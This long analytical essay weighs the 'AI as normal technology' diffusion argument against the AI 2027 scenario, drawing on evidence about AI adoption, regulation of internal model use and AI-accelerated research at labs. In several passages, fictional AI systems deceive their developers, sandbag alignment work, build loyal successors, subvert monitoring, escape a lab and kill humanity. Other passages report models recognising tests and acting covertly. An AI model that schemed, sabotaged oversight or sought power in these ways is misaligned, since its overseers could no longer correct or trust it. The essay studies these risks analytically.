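The AI Futures Project replies more generally that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast adoption goes. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can just type in the treatment plan. The project says that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, a number that one of its writers, a doctor in the San Francisco area, finds plausible. It also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and reports, which the US government denied, that a chatbot had supplied the formula for Donald Trump's tariffs.

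The 76% appears to come from a 2024 survey by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for physicians. The survey had 107 respondents, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024), and was open only to physicians who already used general-purpose language models, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024). They therefore misread the 76%, which is a share of users rather than of all doctors. If, say, a third of all doctors had been using such models at the time, it would have meant about a quarter of doctors.

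Later surveys support the claim better. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports on an American Medical Association poll of nearly 1,700 doctors, in which 81% used AI in their work, more than double the share in 2023. The AI Futures authors had correctly predicted that the number of doctors using AI would only go up. But the most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, and only 17% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, 12% of clinicians say AI influences their clinical decisions significantly, and another 61% say it does to some degree.

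This is a lot of influence to acquire in three years, and one would not expect it from Narayanan and Kapoor's cases. But the chatbot can only advise, not prescribe, and in the 2024 survey 97% of the doctors said they checked its output in some way. Those checks may not catch every error. The American Hospital Association describes a medical executive who asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat a hypothetical urinary infection without mentioning that the patient was pregnant. It recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus. A doctor seeing the patient in person would probably have caught that, but might miss a subtler error and would be unlikely to catch a deliberate one.

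A misaligned system can therefore gain influence quickly through informal use, but it gains authority much more slowly. Influence can be enough if the person asking is powerful and doesn't check the answers, so the tariff story, if true, is more worrying than doctors' use of chatbots. Whether the boldest adopter sets the pace also depends on the effect being considered. National sepsis deaths depend mostly on ordinary hospitals, but a takeover could begin with a single careless adopter if that adopter controlled something worth taking, which a doctor with a chatbot generally does not.

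### Earning trust in small tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still argue that organizations give a system real authority only after they have come to trust it with minor tasks. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

The argument holds only if organisations insist on a good track record before adopting a system, which the hospitals that installed Epic's program did not do. The record must also be informative about how the system will behave. It plainly is for an error-prone system, but a system with hidden aims could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

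A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a system can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is misaligned, that an aligned system passes every test, and that a misaligned one misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it does not recognise as tests. If it cannot recognise any tests, its chance of passing 100 of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and 100 passes reduce the probability that the system is misaligned from 10% to less than 0.1%. If it recognises 99% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, its chance of passing all 100 rises to about 95%, and the probability of misalignment after 100 passes is 9.6%, almost the same as before testing.

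Current models sometimes recognise tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about rules against covert behaviour, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like an alignment test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if it described the situation as a test, and more often if it did not. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

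These figures show that a low failure rate in tests can overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere, which weakens the earned-trust argument. Most of the covert actions were minor, though, and the figures don't establish that either model had a long-term plan.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to deception is better detection. They point out that developers can keep looking for deception after deployment and can examine a model's internals. The OpenAI and Apollo work is partly an example, since researchers found the problem by reading what the models wrote. It is unclear how long this will keep working, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Examining its internals would help in that case, if the methods are good enough. But this argument differs from the one about earning trust, because it relies on the developer's skill at detecting deception rather than on the time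 a system must spend in minor jobs.

### Which laws reach a model that nobody sells

Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation often enforces the safety limits they describe, citing the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. A company can't lawfully sell a diagnostic device in the US without meeting the FDA's requirements, but those requirements don't apply to a model that writes training code for the company that built it.

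The AI Act is broader, but most of it also applies only once a product reaches somebody. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of business. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Article 2(6) exempts models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company might argue that the second exemption covers a model it uses only for AI research, although it is debatable whether commercial AI research counts as scientific under the Act.

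Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals more directly with in-house use. It says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and nobody's rights are affected. Both conditions leave room for dispute. For example, a regulator could decide that an unreleased model used to design the next commercial chatbot is essential to providing that chatbot, but the text does not settle the question. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses, which Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, to December 2027 and August 2028.

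The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, covers more of what happens inside the lab. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models throughout a model's life, including during development. Signatories are also expected to guard against a model copying itself out of the company. But the code is tied to the Act's duties, and the main safety report is due when a model is put on the market. A company that kept its best model in-house could delay that report indefinitely.

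California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest exception. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a sufficiently large model, whether or not anyone outside the company uses it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers, among other things, "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. A developer normally has 15 days to report that a model deceived it to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

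New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so it probably covers internal use to a similar extent, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The only federal measure is an accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes it as an agreement on internal controls and outside auditing. Such controls could in principle cover unreleased models, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

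California's law requires a company to describe its precautions and report on them, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require the company to wait for approval before using a model in-house. On the default schedule, a developer would send the state about eight summaries over a two-year scenario and could keep using the model after each one.

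## AI 2027: which steps depend on others adopting the system

If the law does little to delay in-house use, how much slow adoption elsewhere would protect people depends on how much a misaligned system needs from the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is detailed enough to check this step by step. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to two possible endings. People stay in control in the "slowdown" ending, but in the "race" ending they lose control and later die. When the scenario was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

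### The race ending, step by step

In AI 2027, OpenBrain automates its own research first. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 has sped up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. In January 2027 the company decides not to release the next model, Agent-2, whose safety tests suggest that an escaped copy could hack into servers, install more copies of itself and avoid detection. Agent-3 follows in March. It is a "superhuman coder", meaning it can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Few outsiders know about it. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only external deployment, so it doesn't tell the institute about Agent-3.

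In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the company's managers are sceptical of Agent-3's strategic advice at first, but become less so within months as its short-term decisions turn out well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to come to trust a system in roughly this way, but more slowly. *AI 2027* also assumes that trust grows more slowly among consumers. According to a footnote in the PDF edition, most people at first refuse to let an AI agent buy things unsupervised, but come to allow small purchases over the next few years.

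By September 2027, Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily business and handles its cybersecurity. It is misaligned and hides this. It does not try to escape, because a model that looks trustworthy will get more responsibility anyway, including the job of designing its successor. Testers still find suggestive but inconclusive evidence of its misalignment. Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them.

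A whistleblower leaks the findings in October. The White House and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in-house. By November Agent-4 has built Agent-5 and secretly designed it to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins more autonomy from the committee, and by December cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress are consulting it.

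In the scenario, Agent-5 is released to the public in 2028. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while DeepCent's AI persuades Beijing of the same about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones, where governments waive regulations and AI directs factory construction. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of both AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everybody with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

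| Date in the scenario | Step | Who has to adopt or approve it | Time allowed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to March 2027 | AI takes over coding | OpenBrain's researchers | About a year | Delegated |
| June to September 2027 | AI advises managers, then runs operations and cybersecurity | OpenBrain's managers | About three months | Delegated |
| September to November 2027 | Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself | The committee lets the work continue | About two months | Delegated, then abused |
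| November 2027 | Agent-5 gains autonomy | The committee | Weeks | Delegated |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises the government | Senior officials and politicians | A month to begin, a few more to become a trusted adviser | Delegated |
| **End of 2027** | **Last plausible chance of human control** | | | |
| 2028 | AI enters the armed forces | The American and Chinese militaries | Months | Delegated |
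| 2028 | Economic zones produce a million robots a month | Governments, investors and workers | Less than a year | Delegated |
| 2029 | Consensus-1 replaces both AIs | Both governments | Within the year | Delegated |
| Mid-2030 | The attack | Nobody | Most victims die within hours of the trigger | Unauthorised |

In nearly every row, people knowingly grant the access, although the AI deceives them about its aims. The AI Futures Project therefore cannot defend this particular plot by arguing that an AI might take what it needed without permission. But before the end of 2027, only OpenBrain's staff, a committee with ten votes and some senior officials have to agree. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, which ordinary customers use for work, games and companionship, but Agent-4's rise doesn't depend on their buying it.

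### When people lose control, and when they die

AI 2027 calls December 2027 "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. That is nine months after the superhuman coder arrives and about two and a half years before the attack. Most of the slow, expensive changes to the economy happen between that month and the attack. If the robots had taken ten more years to build, the attack might have come in 2040, but people would not have regained control in the meantime unless they had found out what was going on.

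Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, thinks the enormous inertia of the real world will delay complete societal change, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on a Guardian article. He is probably right, but in AI 2027 that change comes mostly after the loss of control. Murray also thinks an AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to come true. This objection is about capability and applies to the earlier steps as well.

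However, the December date is less secure than it looks. The AI Futures Project writes that Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup then but holds back because people could probably still shut it down. Nothing happens at New Year to remove that ability, but over the following months nobody has a reason to use it, because Agent-5 has subverted the monitoring system and officials accept almost everything it recommends.

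It is also hard to say when people lose control in the strict sense. In early 2028, officials do not oppose Agent-5, because they do not know what it is doing. By late 2029, everybody knows that the AIs could overpower them. People lose the physical ability to shut the system down sometime between these points, but AI 2027 does not give a date.

If people can still stop the AI until armed forces and factories depend on it, then military procurement, and perhaps robot production, has to happen before control is lost. That would make the slow-adoption objection considerably stronger. A defender of AI 2027 could reply that a chance to stop the AI is not plausible if nobody is going to take it. This is reasonable as long as the AI's deception holds, but every extra year would give another whistleblower, or a rival's AI, time to expose it.

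AI 2027 also acknowledges great uncertainty about the pace, stating that the progress it depicts over 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the nine months from March to December would take 45 months, well outside a two-year scenario.

### Do only three adopters matter?

The AI Futures Project replies to the diffusion objection by focusing on the three adopters it considers key: AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. It accepts that industry has higher barriers to adoption, because people have to build robots and refit factories, but expects AI to help with the engineering and the bureaucracy.

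This reply fits the scenario quite well before 2028, when the military hardly figures. It fits 2028 less well, because the economic zones also need trillions of dollars from investors and large numbers of construction workers. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027. In that account, the scenario relies on the zones and the arms race with China to get around the obstacles to diffusion. An arms race could make governments waive rules, but it does not supply the electricians and construction work the zones need.

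Kapoor also expected people to keep an important role in monitoring AI and verifying its work, while Lifland thought that role would last only briefly, until AI systems became the better monitors. In AI 2027, a company makes that transition within months. The software company that handed much of its code review to machines in less than a year is evidence that this can happen, though a bad code change is easier to undo than a bad successor model.

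The strongest evidence about the military concerns contracts. In summer 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI worth up to $200 million each, a step that the AI Futures Project notes its scenario had placed in late 2026. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than a tenth of one percent of a year's defence budget. In the scenario, procurement rules and bureaucracy still slow the department down after it has signed. The early contracts therefore confirm only the prediction about signing, which is an easier step than putting the systems to use.

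The 2025 survey of government employees suggested that staff have also been quick to use AI. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives a workforce of about three million access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. Like the doctors who consult chatbots, these employees may give AI a good deal of influence without giving it formal power.

The department has been slower to give AI systems authority. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that they be designed to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The department wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic did, so we can't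 assume that cautious officials will always slow the handover of authority. Still, permission to use a model for any lawful purpose is much narrower than letting it run a war.

The hardest step to believe is how quickly officials adopt Agent-5 in the last three months of 2027. In October the public learns that OpenBrain's AI may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In November the Oversight Committee is "jubilant" about Agent-5's plans, and by December most of the officials with access are talking to it for hours every day.

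AI 2027 says that this does not require superhuman persuasion, and that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too strong. A typical lobbyist whose client had just been through a scandal of that size would consider it a success to keep the contract, and would rarely win the client broad new powers within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations hand over authority only gradually is most persuasive here.

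On the other hand, the committee members have already voted once to carry on, and nothing visibly bad has happened since. They also believe China is only months behind. Six people can decide to continue, although two changed votes would have been enough to stop Agent-4.

In the scenario, AI gains control of the future through a series of smaller grants of control, each of which looks useful at the time, without anyone ever deciding to hand over the future. Open opposition to a handover may therefore not prevent one. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that many people, himself included, oppose giving the future over to AI, and that many also see very strong forces pushing towards it once a superintelligence exists.

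### A plot that needs less permission

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a different scenario. An AI called Sable secretly copies itself out of the company that trained it. It gets money and computing power without permission and uses human helpers, most of whom don't know what they are helping. Later it releases a disease, and people turn to AI systems for the treatments and labour they need to survive.

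People hand over power in this story too. The company runs Sable on an enormous number of chips at the start, and a desperate society gives AI more after the disease spreads. But Sable can escape its developer without any committee or army trusting it. If every government had banned its staff from using AI for ten years, Agent-5 would lose its main route to influence over the state, while Sable's escape would go ahead almost unchanged.

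Slow adoption is therefore a much stronger objection to AI 2027 than to Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario. Anyone who doubts their scenario has to question something else, such as whether an AI could steal so much unnoticed or use intermediaries to do the laboratory work for a disease.

In AI 2027, the system prefers to gain power through access that people give it, but it may have other routes. Agent-4 does not try to escape because it expects to be promoted, and Agent-5 rejects a coup because it expects waiting to be a safer way to win. If officials had avoided relying on Agent-5, it would have had to choose between waiting longer and taking more risk. Either would have helped everyone else, because a longer wait gives people more time to catch the system and a riskier attempt is more likely to fail. But slow adoption would not have guaranteed a delay of any minimum number of years.

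### How reality compares so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario fits into twelve months would take about eighteen.

The clearest shortfall was in capability. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The forecasters also judged that AI was speeding up research at AI companies less than they had predicted. Progress on this measure was only 17% of the predicted pace, but most of the gap came from a change in the starting point. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early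 2025. Progress was closer to the forecast on coding tasks, where METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, provides the measure. There it was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' original model.

*AI 2027*'s predictions about commercial adoption were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, though its valuation did not reach the level predicted for June 2025 until October. For 2026, the scenario depicts the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), reported that Anthropic had passed that by the end of July. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, since a few heavy users can account for much of it, but these figures give no sign that a shortage of customers was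 slowing the scenario.

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) called the commercial rollout of AI agents lackluster, citing a checkout service that OpenAI piloted with Walmart to disappointing results. *AI 2027* had predicted that consumer agents would struggle while coding and research agents improved out of public view, and that is largely what happened. Observer also estimated that the effects of existing AI would take more than a decade to work through institutions, even if all progress stopped. That estimate is compatible with research moving quickly inside AI companies.

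The AI Futures Project's next assessment, its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90%. The least accurate quantitative prediction was now the one about public salience, since the survey the authors used showed no rise in how much people cared about AI. They also lowered their rating of the scenario's account of China, in which the government starts merging the country's AI efforts in mid-2026, because they think they would probably have heard by now if it had done so.

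These misses concern how people and governments respond to AI, and the one about China directly affects the adoption steps. The committee's vote, the military build-up and the economic zones all depend on American fear of a close Chinese rival. Without that fear, officials would have less reason to hand over power so quickly. However, *AI 2027* was about right on the capability gap with China, predicting six months when the actual gap was around seven. It also expected leads of three to nine months between American companies, but the actual leads were zero to two. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version in which two American rivals are each one month behind OpenBrain. Domestic competition might make a company almost as reluctant to pause as competition with China would.

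The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both later and earlier. In January 2026, Antena 3 reported that autonomous coding was now forecast for the early 2030s and superintelligence for 2034. By April the dates were moving earlier again, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

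The second-quarter forecasts gave slightly earlier dates still. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Brendan, who joined the forecast for this round, was more cautious, giving a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

One of the new methods is simple enough to do by hand. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up coding at AI companies. The method assumes that *u* − 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's estimates are a current *u* of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a *u* of 20 for the automated coder:

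months remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives the spring of 2028, counting from the summer of 2026. But the date depends heavily on the current value of *u*, which nobody has measured well. If *u* is 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, the wait is 13 months. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is almost four years.

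All these forecasts now assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow them down. They therefore estimate when the capability could exist and leave open how long managers, officials and generals would take to hand anything over to AI systems. AI 2027's most important handovers start in mid-2027, so even if all its predictions for 2025 and 2026 came true, that would be only weak evidence that the handovers would happen as fast as AI 2027 assumes.

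## AI companies using their own models for research

In *AI 2027*, the first handover to AI happens among OpenBrain's researchers, who face few of the obstacles that slow adoption at a hospital or a car maker. An AI company already has the model, and the people who use it work alongside the people who trained it. They need no approval to begin, since even the laws that cover internal use mostly require reports. Managers can also reorganise a team to make better use of the model without waiting for an old factory to wear out.

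The AI Futures Project claims that concerns about diffusion speed "lose most of their force" inside AI companies. It expects rapid adoption there to drive an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast gains in AI capability. The resulting systems could help with the slower steps outside those companies, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

The adoption part of this claim has held up well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher was using them every day, with daily computing worth more than $600 at the prices outside customers pay. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

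Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the combined hours of all kinds of agents first exceeded human hours in March. The two companies count different staff and agents, so the ratios don't show that Anthropic is ahead.

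American factories took about twenty years to go from 5% electric power to half. Comparing them with two AI companies sets a whole economy against two firms, but at this stage a two-year scenario needs fast adoption at only one firm. The same difference in scale makes fast adoption inside AI companies weak evidence about the rest of the economy. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, Wilmers and colleagues caution that other employers could not copy many of Anthropic's practices.

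### What the companies count

The companies have published several measures that are more direct evidence of research speed than heavy use, which does not prove that research is going faster. The simplest is the share of code that AI writes. In 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. In May 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the code it merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

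Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a guess that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code. Some of the extra work at Anthropic was clearly useful, though. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years, but probably nobody would have spent that long on it, so the time saved is partly hypothetical.

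In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude models then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level of automation.

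The levels come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution to reach AL5.

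By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may overstate how much changed. A task counts as led by Claude once it reaches AL4, so if a lot of work was just short of that level in February, a modest improvement could have moved much of it over the threshold at once. Another problem is that Claude does the rating. If it overestimates what models can do, the index will be too high, and a second copy of Claude might well make the same mistake.

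OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had one. The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is still substantial. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

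OpenAI next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it does not yet know how to get all the way to full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Is the research actually faster?

None of these measures shows how quickly the models themselves are improving. In spring 2026 the evidence for a faster pace was thin. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded that AI was clearly helping researchers get more done, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much.

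The best evidence since then comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to staff, training information, computing figures and results from unreleased models. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, gives the main findings. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR estimated that progress was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR did not think growth in computing power explained the change, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research and development.

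Eighty percent of a 90% increase is 72%, so on these figures AI use alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR considers the 80% very uncertain. Its index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in supporting the conclusions, so METR warned that the public has to trust its judgement more than usual.

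Despite those reservations, METR's estimate is a much more direct measurement than a count of code. It also makes the sceptical view of the spring look too cautious. *AI 2027* had AI speeding up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, and the AI Futures Project later judged that reality was far behind the scenario on this point. METR's estimate suggests that some of that gap has since closed. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because METR's covers overall progress, including the effect of more computing power.

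A steady 1.9-fold speedup would fit a little under four years of progress at the old pace into two, which is not an explosion. Whether that is enough for a two-year scenario depends on how far away the dangerous system was to begin with. A system that was ten years away at the old pace would take more than five, so the scenario would need the acceleration to keep growing. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more.

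### Amdahl's law

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. In informal Slack polls that October, some employees estimated as much as twelve times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research showing that such surveys are hard to calibrate, so the answers may be too high. But even if every answer were accurate, a company could progress less than twice as fast as it would without AI.

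The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that Anthropic also applies to its own organisation. Let *p* be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* the number of times faster that share now goes. If the steps follow one another, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 80 days of work in a 100-day project ten times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 days of work still take 20. The project now takes 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining 20 days would limit the overall speed-up to 5 times.

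| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Limit, however fast that share goes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Anthropic's 80% can't be used as *p* in this table, because it is a share of code and *p* is a share of time. Suppose, hypothetically, that writing code takes 30% of a researcher's week. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly, it saves 24% of the week, and the overall speed-up is only about 1.3.

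The formula also helps interpret METR's result. If AI use has made research 1.7 times as fast, it might be speeding up a little under half of the work tenfold and the rest not at all. Or it might be making 90% of the work only 1.8 times as fast, where 90% is roughly the share that Anthropic puts at "collaborates" or above. The second reading seems to better fit a company whose researchers still direct most of what the models do.

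In a joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project agreed that, until strong AGI exists, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck. They expected total progress to accelerate, "but not dramatically so".

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a single moment at which a company achieves recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project replies that its model contains no such moment, only a continuous curve that becomes very steep. The disagreement is hard to settle early because most of the possible acceleration comes from automating the last few percent of the work. Going from 50% to 80% automation raises the maximum speedup from 2 times to 5 times, while going from 95% to 99% raises it from 20 times to 100 times. A company could therefore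 follow the AI Futures Project's curve for years and see only modest gains. The acceleration might also become large before all the work was automated, a possibility that METR thought Anthropic's risk report had overlooked.

However, the last few percent may be the hardest part to automate. The law also assumes that a company keeps doing the same work in the same proportions, but Anthropic's staff take on jobs they would never have attempted without AI. This raises the amount of work done by more than the formula allows, though not necessarily its value.

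### People as the bottleneck

Much of the remaining delay currently comes from limited human attention. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. According to Business Today, setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer told the researchers about facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

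The agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. In an hour-long session, that means 12 minutes of work and 48 minutes of waiting, so the session would still take 48 minutes if the agent were infinitely fast, but only 12 if the person answered instantly. Some of this waiting does little to slow the work, because people deliberately run several agents at once. Still, a company could speed up its work more by having agents ask staff fewer questions than by using a faster model.

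The human approval bottleneck protects people, since the person approving the work might notice that something is wrong with it. It is also the bottleneck that an AI company has most reason to remove, and the company can remove it without asking anyone. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these go to a human.

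Human oversight at Anthropic already depends heavily on AI systems to select what people review. That may be sensible, since nobody could read a billion decisions. But if those systems shared a misaligned agent's aims, or just its blind spots, the reviewers would have little evidence of the problem.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but argue that the resulting loss of control will act as a check, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This should work against errors that cost the company money, but a misaligned system that did excellent research would not look like bad business until it was too late. The essay also warns that a person who has to approve every action tends to start approving them without real scrutiny. It recommends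 monitoring instead, which is more or less what Anthropic is doing.

### Judgement and computing power

If companies stop asking people, the models will have to choose the research themselves. Anthropic thinks people are still clearly better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up. To try to measure the gap, the company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the models' suggestions with what the researcher had chosen. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

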